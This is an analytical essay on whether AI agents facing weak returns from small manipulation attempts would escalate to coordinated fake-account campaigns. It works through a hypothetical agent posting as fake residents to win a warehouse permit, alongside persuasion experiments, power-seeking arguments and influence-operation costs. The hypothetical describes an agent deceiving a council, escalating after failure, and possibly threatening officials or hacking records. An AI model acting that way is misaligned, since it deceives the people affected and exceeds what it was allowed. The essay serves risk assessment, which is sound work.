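# Do weak returns on small manipulation attempts push AI agents toward large coordinated campaigns?

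## The question and what has to be estimated

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, code or a messaging account. Some of the goals people set for agents depend on what other people decide, such as whether a customer buys or an official signs. An agent with such a goal can argue its case honestly, or it can manipulate people, for instance by posing as someone it is not. If manipulating one person gains it little, the agent might give up on manipulation, or it might conclude that only a large coordinated effort will work. Judging the risk requires knowing which of these is more likely, and that depends on several quantities that can be estimated separately.

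### Terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent much as above, and adds that it works with little or no human oversight. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes making plans and coping with uncertain outcomes. These abilities matter here because an agent that plans can compare a small effort with a large one before trying either, and an agent that copes with uncertainty can change course when the first try fails. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its planning selects actions according to whether they bring that thing about.

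Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make roughly the same distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, while manipulation weakens or bypasses that scrutiny. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but using fake identities is clearly illegitimate.

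Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) separately from how far people's beliefs or behaviour shift afterwards (its efficacy). In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a low success rate is poor evidence that an agent will rarely try to manipulate people.

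A small attempt at manipulation targets one or a few people through one or a few accounts. A coordinated campaign runs many accounts or conversations toward one goal while making them appear independent. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African information ecosystems, uses "coordination" in this sense, for actions that serve a shared objective behind seemingly independent personas. The paper reserves "swarm" for something more autonomous, and excludes accounts that only repost central messages on a fixed schedule. A coordinated campaign does not need that autonomy, so a hundred crude accounts would count.

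### The permit case

Suppose a town council is consulting the public on a permit for a new warehouse, and the developer has told an AI agent to get the permit approved. If the agent did nothing, the council would have a 40% chance of approving the permit. The agent could post supportive comments from 1, 10 or 100 fake accounts, each posing as a different resident.

Posting from one account is a small attempt, while posting from a hundred is a coordinated campaign. Posting from ten is also a coordinated campaign, though a modest one, because the ten comments carry extra weight only if the council believes ten separate people wrote them. The agent can also act honestly by submitting a statement in the developer's name or suggesting changes to the plans that would meet the residents' objections.

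### The argument for going large

The worry can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Small attempts yield little.
2. Results rise faster than size, over the range of sizes the agent can reach.
3. The agent wants the end enough to pay for size.
4. So the agent runs a large campaign.

The first premise is plausible for brief contact between strangers. An older forum post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, gives an evolutionary reason: people who were easily persuaded by untrusted parties would have fared badly, so easy methods of manipulation should be rare. The same post predicts much larger effects from long relationships, such as those people form with AI companions. A small attempt could therefore still be effective. For example, an agent could spend months corresponding with a single council member, and counting accounts would not reveal it.

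Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for the second premise in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They argue that people revise their opinions more according to what their peers seem to think than according to evidence, so many apparently independent voices can manufacture a consensus that one voice cannot. The measured case they cite gives the premise less support. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the limits of human operators, which they expect AI to remove. They may be right, but this is a forecast. The 2016 case does show that a campaign can be very large and still be on the flat part of the curve.

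### What "faster than size" means

Average return is the total result divided by the effort spent, while marginal return is the extra result from one more unit of effort. If 10 accounts raise the chance of approval by 2 percentage points, the average return is 0.2 points per account. If an eleventh account would add 0.5 points, the marginal return at that size is 0.5 points. The marginal return is what matters to an agent deciding whether to expand its campaign.

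Three shapes of response cover most possibilities. The invented figures below are the percentage points that fake accounts add to the council's 40% chance of approving.

| Response | 1 account | 10 accounts | 40 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Increasing | 0.002 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 20 |
| S-shaped | 0.05 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

In the gradual response, every account adds 0.2 points, so average and marginal returns are equal at every size. In the increasing response, each extra account adds on average about 0.02 points between 1 and 10 accounts and 0.22 points between 10 and 100. The S-shaped response starts near zero, climbs by about 0.5 points per account between 10 and 40 accounts, and then climbs by only 0.05 points per account. Its average return falls from about 0.43 points per account at 40 accounts to 0.2 at 100.

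All three rows start near zero and end at 20. The worry about large campaigns arises because one account achieves almost nothing, but that fact is consistent with any of the three rows, and also with a fourth in which every value is zero. It therefore cannot settle whether weak returns push agents toward large campaigns.

The table also shows that the second premise is stronger than the conclusion needs. With a gradual response, 100 accounts still have a hundred times the effect of one, so if extra accounts cost almost nothing, the agent has a reason to run all of them even without increasing returns. An S-shaped response gives the agent a reason to pass the steep part of the curve and then stop, which in this example means somewhere near 40 accounts, well short of 100.

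### The argument against going large

Size has a price besides effort, and it supports an opposing argument:

1. Every added account gives someone another chance to notice.
2. The exposure of one account can expose the others.
3. Exposure provokes countermeasures that cancel the gain and can leave the agent worse off than if it had done nothing.
4. So beyond some size, and possibly from the start, a larger campaign is worth less to the agent than a smaller one.

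Schroeder and colleagues explain that methods for finding coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar across accounts to be independent. Such methods can't catch a lone account and start to work only as a campaign grows. They also expect AI-run personas, with varied slang and posting rhythms, to get past detectors built for cruder bots, and they describe defence as an arms race in which the realistic aim is to make discovery more likely and more expensive for the attacker. How steeply the risk of detection rises with campaign size therefore has to be estimated from data, and the answer may change from year to year.

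Whether the third premise holds depends on the agent's goal. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators might welcome exposure, because news of manipulation spreads confusion as effectively as the manipulation itself. Confusion doesn't help the permit agent, and if the council discovers the fake residents, it can throw out their comments, discount the genuine supporters too, and refuse the permit. An agent with one specific goal therefore has more to lose from discovery than an operator who wants people to distrust everything.

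The two arguments conflict only in their conclusions. A campaign's results can grow faster than its size while its risk of exposure grows faster still. Which size is worthwhile, if any, depends on both rates and on the stakes.

### Starting large, growing after a failure, or changing method

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether an agent that already knows small attempts are weak would plan a large campaign from the start. The second is whether an agent that has just posted from one account, and seen no movement in the council, would then use 10 or 100 accounts. The second question is about escalation, meaning a move after failure to more effort, more accounts or more harmful means.

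The answers can differ. A planning agent that knows it faces the S-shaped response never posts from a single account, because it expects that to be wasted effort. It either starts with about 40 accounts or leaves the consultation alone. This case is awkward for an assessor because no small failed attempt comes first as a warning. An agent that scales up only after failing does give that warning. It also has a harder inference to make, because one failure is consistent with every row of the table, so what it should conclude depends on what it expected beforehand.

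A third possibility is that the agent drops manipulation and turns to other means. Some are harmless, such as amending the plans or telling the developer that the permit is unlikely. Others are worse than fake comments, such as threatening a council member or breaking into the council's systems to alter the record of the consultation. An assessor who measures only the number of accounts would score all of these as a success for the defence.

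### Where the worry comes from

The concern that an agent would do something big to achieve an ordinary goal comes from an older argument about power, which Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review in *Artificial Intelligence*. The core of the argument is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. If the thesis is true, many different agents have some reason to seek power whatever they ultimately want, and influence over decision-makers is one form of power.

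*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes the idea precise by defining an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option keeps open every possibility that another does, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then ranking the options by power doesn't determine what the agent will do. The theory is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and relatively little can be predicted from it where power is dispersed and seeking it has serious downsides. Tarsney concludes that it would be most interesting to calculate how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very harmful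 to it. The permit agent faces a small version of that problem. Even if it runs its best campaign, the council has a 40% chance of refusing, before accounting for the risk of exposure.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that an agent will misbehave only if its best option that involves misbehaving beats its best option that does not. Having some incentive to misbehave is not enough. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and thinks she has a 50% chance of success, which would mean $10 million and a life on the run. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears being caught and how content she is in her job. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, applies the same comparison to milder acts, including manipulating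 humans. It also notes that the classic argument relies on the assumption that success is easy, and that the trade-offs become much more complicated without it.

The main objection is to the third premise, that the agent wants the end enough. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad could use money for many goals, but also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not necessarily rob a bank even with no risk of arrest. Agents have several goals and need not sacrifice the others to pursue one.

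This is a good objection to the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an agent would post ten fake comments on a warehouse permit. Thorstad accepts that people sometimes bend their scruples, and a modest deception requires much less bending than a robbery. But the gain is also smaller, so we don't yet know whether the third premise holds in the permit case, and it has to be tested on actual agents.

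### What to estimate

For the permit case, and for any real case like it, the judgement comes down to these quantities:

- The change in the chance of success that one small attempt brings, outside the laboratory if possible.
- The shape of the response between the smallest and largest sizes the agent could manage, and above all whether it has a steep part and where that part begins.
- The cost of setting up a campaign at all, and the cost of each further account.
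- The detection rate, which is the chance that any one account exposes the effort it belongs to, and how the risk to the whole effort grows as accounts are added.
- What the agent loses on exposure, and whether that loss is the same for 1 account as for 100.
- How much the agent values success against its other aims, including any aversion to deceiving people.
- The value of its best alternative, whether that is an honest statement, giving up or some more harmful method.
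- What the agent itself believes about all of these, before a first attempt and after a failed one. An agent that overrates its chances can launch a campaign that a correct calculation would have ruled out.

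## Measuring what one small attempt achieves

The return on one attempt is the difference it makes to the outcome, which nobody can observe in a single case. If a fake resident writes to a council and the council then approves a permit, it might have done so anyway. Researchers therefore compare groups. They randomly assign several thousand people to have either a persuasive or a neutral conversation, then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average answers estimates the average effect of the persuasive conversation.

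Such an experiment measures the effect on people who have agreed to talk, usually within minutes of the conversation. The return on a real attempt is that effect multiplied by the chance that the target engages at all, the share of the effect that lasts until the target decides, and a discount for the difference between a paid survey and ordinary life. If several people decide together, the return is also multiplied by the chance that the target's vote settles the outcome.

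In the permit case, the agent might write to an undecided council member from its one fake account a month before the vote to try to start a conversation.

| Step | Assumption | Percentage points left |
|---|---|---|
| The member has the conversation, under survey conditions | Support rises by 13 points | 13 |
| A month passes before the vote | 5 of the 13 points survive | 5 |
| The member has to reply in the first place | 10% chance | 0.5 |
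| The member pays less attention than a survey participant | Half the effect | 0.25 |
| The member's vote has to decide the outcome | 20% chance | 0.05 |

The first two figures come from an experiment on immigration policy by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The other three are invented. The attempt raises the chance of approval from 40% to 40.05%, so the agent would need about 2,000 such cases to gain one extra permit. None of the assumptions is especially pessimistic, but the increase is small because four fractions are multiplied together.

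An error in any row changes the answer proportionally. If the chance that a council member replies is only 1%, the gain falls to 0.005 points, and if a reply is certain, it rises to 0.5. The calculation also treats the rows as independent, which is doubtful, since someone who answers a stranger about a warehouse may be easier or harder to persuade than someone who doesn't.

### How far one conversation moves people

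The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversations, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The best combination of model, prompt and training moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

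Conversation accounted for part of this. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A comment in a public consultation is a written message, so it should be less persuasive than the exchange in the worked example. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a single generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues think such earlier null results reflect smaller samples, and given their numbers they are probably right about interaction. The two papers nearly agree on tailoring, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average.

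Elections are a harder test than policy questions, because people often know the candidates and have already picked a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the elections, they randomly assigned the AI to argue for one of the two leading candidates. According to Scientific American, the US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, who rated their preference from 0 to 100. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted preferences in all four settings, and Lin and colleagues report effects well above those usually found for political advertising.

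When Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and persuasive videos in the same experiments, the chatbots' advantage disappeared. In their first study, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain why he supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or discussed the question with a chatbot. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points. In the second study, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. So AI conversations are persuasive, and ordinary advertisements are too when people have to watch them.

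### How long it lasts, and who listens

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they recontacted people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader about four to ten months earlier.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
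| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | Five weeks | About 5 of 13 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The estimates at around a month agree well. The later figure for attitudes is higher than steady fading would produce, since an effect that lost 60% of its remaining size every month would be down to a hundredth of 1% of its original size after ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ, but most of the loss seems to come early, while a small part of the effect persists. The council votes only once, so only fading between the contact and the vote matters for the permit.

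Far more of the effect is lost because few people engage with the chatbot than because people forget the conversation. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. If each of those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect per person who saw the advertisement was 0.04 points.

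Real campaigns in 2026 have had similar reply rates. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters on behalf of a group supporting one candidate, and just over 10,000 answered, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a higher rate from one vendor, which said that 5–10% of people respond and 10–20% of those continue for ten texts or more. At those rates, only 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a long exchange. The vendor also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, or about one conversation per hundred messages.

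None of these figures measures how many votes changed. Turnout is easier to check, and Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports a small but real increase.

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Anyone predicting an AI agent's influence should therefore first consider how many people it can reach, and then how persuasive it is.

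Chen and colleagues combined exposure and effect to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, which came to $48–74 for AI conversation and $100 for video advertising. Their assumptions heavily favor the chatbot, as they partly acknowledge. They assumed that a conversation works as well in ordinary life as in the survey, but that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the median guess of 14%, the same formula puts advertising at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

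### Three reasons for a weak return

A small attempt can fail because few people listen, because those who listen are barely influenced, or because one person who can block it does. The result is the same all three ways, but a larger effort would help much more in some cases than in others.

Low reach is the problem that a larger campaign solves most directly. If each person contacted has an independent 1% chance of starting a conversation, contacting one person will almost certainly fail, while contacting a hundred gives a 63% chance of at least one conversation. But the number of people available to contact is limited. Prolific, the survey platform Chen and colleagues used, has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

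When each attempt barely changes a listener's mind, whether a larger campaign helps depends on how the outcome is decided. Small shifts add up if the outcome depends on a total, such as a vote share or a count of signatures. They add up less readily in one person. Repeated conversations might compound, but Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question for future work, and a council member who has heard the case for the warehouse three times may learn nothing new from a fourth. Many apparently separate sources might also persuade someone when one source can't, but that is a different mechanism from repetition and needs its own evidence.

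A larger campaign may do nothing to change a gatekeeper's refusal. If the planning officer has to reject any warehouse on a flood plain, and the site is on one, neither one comment nor a hundred will have any effect. The 63% calculation also fails in this case, because it assumes a hundred people who might each say yes for their own reasons, whereas the officer is one person with the same reason for refusing every time. Size could still matter indirectly if the officer answers to elected councillors who care about public opinion. But the agent would then be trying to influence the councillors, and every row of the calculation would need new numbers.

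An assessor can tell these failures apart. If the messages don't reach people, nobody replies. If they reach people but don't persuade them, people reply but keep their opinions. If a gatekeeper holds firm, opinions may change while the decision does not. An assessor who records only that the attempt failed loses the information needed to judge whether a larger one would succeed. The persuasion experiments described here don't supply that information, since they measure members of the public who have no duty to refuse anything.

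### Where the measurement goes wrong

Survey participants are a captive audience. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, they had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before moving on. The experts' guesses about real-world effects ranged from 1% to 60% of the survey effect, so the proper discount is very uncertain. It is even more uncertain for conversations, because the experts were guessing about video advertisements that viewers can't skip. There is some evidence that participants don't stay only because they have to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had signed up to take surveys for money. People who came to Chen and colleagues' chatbot through Meta engaged with it less than the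 survey participants did.

Readers can also mistake a change in stated opinion for a vote. The "persuaded voters" in Chen and colleagues' prices are people who said they supported a tuition policy, and nobody cast a ballot on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how much this matters, because it measured opinions and actions in the same experiments. The researchers asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and counted only those who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

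Those effects are large, and opinion measures would not have predicted which conversations produced them. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, the correlation between the effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. In the second study, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing minds and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already had. For the permit, the most productive single conversation may therefore be with a real resident who already likes the warehouse but hasn't yet written in, and it would require no deception.

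That points to the third mistake, which is to count honest argument as manipulation. Most of these experiments measure persuasion of every kind, and what an assessor of manipulation needs is the extra effect of deceiving people. Three results suggest that in a single conversation the extra is small:

- When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.
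- In Chen and colleagues' first study, a chatbot that claimed to be human moved people no further than one that admitted to being an AI.
- Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the public-policy conversations these tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies, against 8.8% when it had the hidden goal but no such instruction. Both versions changed more minds than a set of one-sided information cards, with no significant difference between them.

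Results were less reassuring in other domains. On investment, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned toward, and on health supplements it was better at reversing people's opinions. Results from India also differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reassuring result in one country may not hold in another.

We can also learn little from the three results about how much the agent gains by posing as a neighbour instead of writing openly for the developer. A fake resident lies mainly about who they are, and that lie matters because councils give weight to people who live near the site. Claiming to be human in a chat about tuition fees is only loosely similar.

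### The case that single attempts are no longer weak

Older results might be out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues compared recent models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat them by 4.6 points. It also beat canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them, by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

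The AI was also better than the canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for over several years. The AI increased the share given by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers by 6.6. These results are evidence that a stranger can achieve a lot in one text conversation, and I don't think the survey setting is enough reason to dismiss them.

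One objection is that, even if these results are correct, the conditions that produced them don't often arise outside experiments. The median conversation about attitudes in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, and about 99 in 100 Wisconsin voters didn't answer the text message. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news however much AI they use, and lasting change in public opinion to remain difficult. It is also unclear whether the results of the election experiments would hold in a real campaign, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

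An agent posing as a resident has a further disadvantage, because it would have to write at human length and speed to be convincing. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, participants found it more human, and its lead over the debaters, who had by then been coached, fell to zero. Under those limits, the agent would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, so its attempts would not be weak if residents paid attention to them.

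Some targets are already paying attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and an AI system they have chosen to consult doesn't need to win their attention first. Nor does an agent writing to the employee who supervises it and reads its messages as part of the job, or to a planning officer who has to read every comment on the warehouse. Reply rates from text campaigns are the wrong measure for these targets, and a single attempt could achieve much more than it would with a stranger.

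## Whether a larger campaign reaches people more cheaply

If a small attempt fails because hardly anyone listens, the obvious remedy is to contact more people. Whether an agent can afford to do that depends partly on whether contact gets cheaper with size. Economies of scale are a fall in the cost per person reached as a campaign grows. They arise because an operator pays some costs only once, however many people the campaign goes on to reach:

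cost per person reached = F / R + c

The cost per person is F / R + c, where F is the fixed cost of setting up the campaign, R is the number of people reached, and c is the cost of each contact. As R grows, F / R shrinks toward zero, so the cost per person falls toward c but never below it.

In the permit case, suppose the fake residents also post in the town's online groups to persuade real residents to support the warehouse. Studying the site and inventing plausible residents costs $50. Each account then costs $1 and reaches 20 people, so c is 5 cents.

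| Accounts | People reached | Set-up cost per person | Contact cost per person | Total per person | Total per person if set-up costs only $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2.50 | $0.05 | $2.55 | $0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.30 | $0.075 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $0.025 | $0.05 | $0.075 | $0.053 |

With a $50 set-up, the cost per person is 34 times lower at 100 accounts than at one, and most of the saving comes from the first ten accounts. If AI does most of the set-up work, as in the last column, every size gets cheaper, but the advantage of 100 accounts over one shrinks to less than sixfold. Cheap set-up therefore weakens the cost argument for a large campaign, because small campaigns no longer have a large set-up cost to spread over the people they reach. It also lets an agent with only $105 run a campaign of 100 accounts.

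### What AI makes cheaper

Influence operations used to need a lot of staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Russian Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing content around the 2016 US election. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimated that this kind of labour cost an average of $0.44 per post, based on press reports suggesting that Russian operations paid about $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and set quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At 2023 prices, a commercial language model could write a short post for less than a quarter of a cent.

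Musser expected most operators to have a person check the model's drafts, so the comparison also had to include the reviewer's time. Using a model is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w / αL + IC) / p < w / L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, IC is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Since IC is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model pays for itself once more than a quarter of its drafts are usable, and a quarter was also the average threshold across Musser's 10,000 simulated sets of assumptions. With 75% of drafts usable, an operator would save more than $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, about two-thirds of the writing bill.

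These are historical prices, and an AI agent that checks its own drafts doesn't need the reviewer either. But the model's point about size still holds. An extra post costs the same whether it is the tenth or the ten-millionth, so writing never gave large campaigns a cost advantage. AI lowers c. On Musser's estimates, 100 short posts would cost the permit agent $44 from human writers and about $1 from a model, which is a trivial saving.

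Only one study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), has followed a real operation as it adopted AI. The operation was DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the switch because some articles included stray pieces of the instructions to the model. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's more active period before the switch, and the articles covered a wider range of topics.

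To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues had 880 American adults read articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's thesis. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and readers found the site equally credible before and after the switch. So the operators got more than twice the output with no clear loss of persuasiveness. Wack and colleagues don't know what the operation spent, and can't rule out that something else changed inside it at the same time.

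They also measured articles published, not people reached. DC Weekly's thousands of routine articles probably served as cover for a little over a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Publishing more than twice as many routine articles doesn't double the number of stories like this one.

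AI has also cut the cost of working across languages. DC Weekly used it to turn Russian state media into English articles. In a romance scam described in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), Chinese-speaking supervisors used it to communicate with Indonesian workers. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) thinks the cost of entry has fallen enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. This fits what a lower F should do, which is to increase the number of operators without necessarily making them larger.

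### What an operator still has to pay for

Fake identities have a market price. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for the text-message verification that most platforms require before opening an account, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) is the *Science* paper behind it. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

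| Country | One verification | 100 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 |

The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices also vary by platform, from $0.08 on Meta's to $1.02 on WhatsApp. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. At $0.26 a try and a 21% success rate, a working account costs $1.24.

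Vendors, rather than buyers, have the economies of scale in this market. A vendor can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which spreads the card's cost over many customers. Someone who buys a single account benefits from this without running a large campaign. Large buyers may even pay more, since verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the month before national elections, probably because demand rose.

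Verification alone doesn't give an account followers, a history or connections to other accounts. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes how an operator linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media brand, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, which six X accounts then posted. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. The account with the largest reach had over 600,000 followers and the one with the smallest had 827. The same model wrote all the tweets at the same cost, so nearly all the difference in views must have come from the audience each account already had.

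Building trust takes time as well as money. AI can keep a hundred personas posting every day without human labour, but a two-year posting history still takes two years to build. Some operators instead claim ties to organisations people already trust. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute's website lists UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denies. Most of the operation's posts still got few views.

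For the permit agent, the remaining costs depend mainly on how the council checks who responds. If the consultation accepts any name and email address, adding a hundred fake residents costs almost nothing. If it checks names against the electoral roll, the price of a Facebook verification is irrelevant.

### What large campaigns have achieved

The 2016 Russian operation is the best-measured large campaign. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election year and collected the posts of everyone those users followed. Extrapolating from this sample, they estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts in the eight months before the vote.

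The posts behind that total were spread unevenly across users. The most exposed 10% of users accounted for 98% of exposures, and the top 1% for the 70% already mentioned, compared with only 24% for posts from American news media. Among the Russian accounts, 1% provided 89% of the content that reached people's feeds, and most of the others added almost nothing to the campaign's reach. On average, an account in that top 1% contributed about 800 times as much as one of the others.

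Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions, their view of how polarised the candidates were, or their vote. The estimated effect on voting for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The study was observational and covered only Twitter, and it counted people as exposed if a post appeared in their feed, whether or not they read it. It also couldn't capture the indirect effect that Eady and colleagues think may have been the largest, convincing Americans that the campaign had worked. But it's strong evidence against the idea that millions of potential views add up to a large change in votes.

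More recent campaigns have not been studied that way. Most reports of their results come from OpenAI, which bans the accounts involved and rates each operation on the Brookings Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains that a rating of 1 means a campaign stayed within one community or platform, and 6 means it triggered a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on one Russian and one Iranian operation. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* lists the ratings.

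| Operation | Main method | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations, 2024 | Posts and comments | None above 2 | Dark Reading |
| Russia-linked, Argentina, February 2026 | Fake news pages, matching comments, some articles on regional news sites | Low end of 4 | Help Net Security |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting the institute | Low end of 3 | Council on Foreign Relations |
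| Iranian comments, October 2026 | Social media comments | 2 | Qazinform |
| Iranian articles, October 2026 | Fake journalists writing for real outlets | 4 | Qazinform |
| Russian operation, October 2026 | Fake think tank, impersonation, forgeries | 5 | Qazinform |

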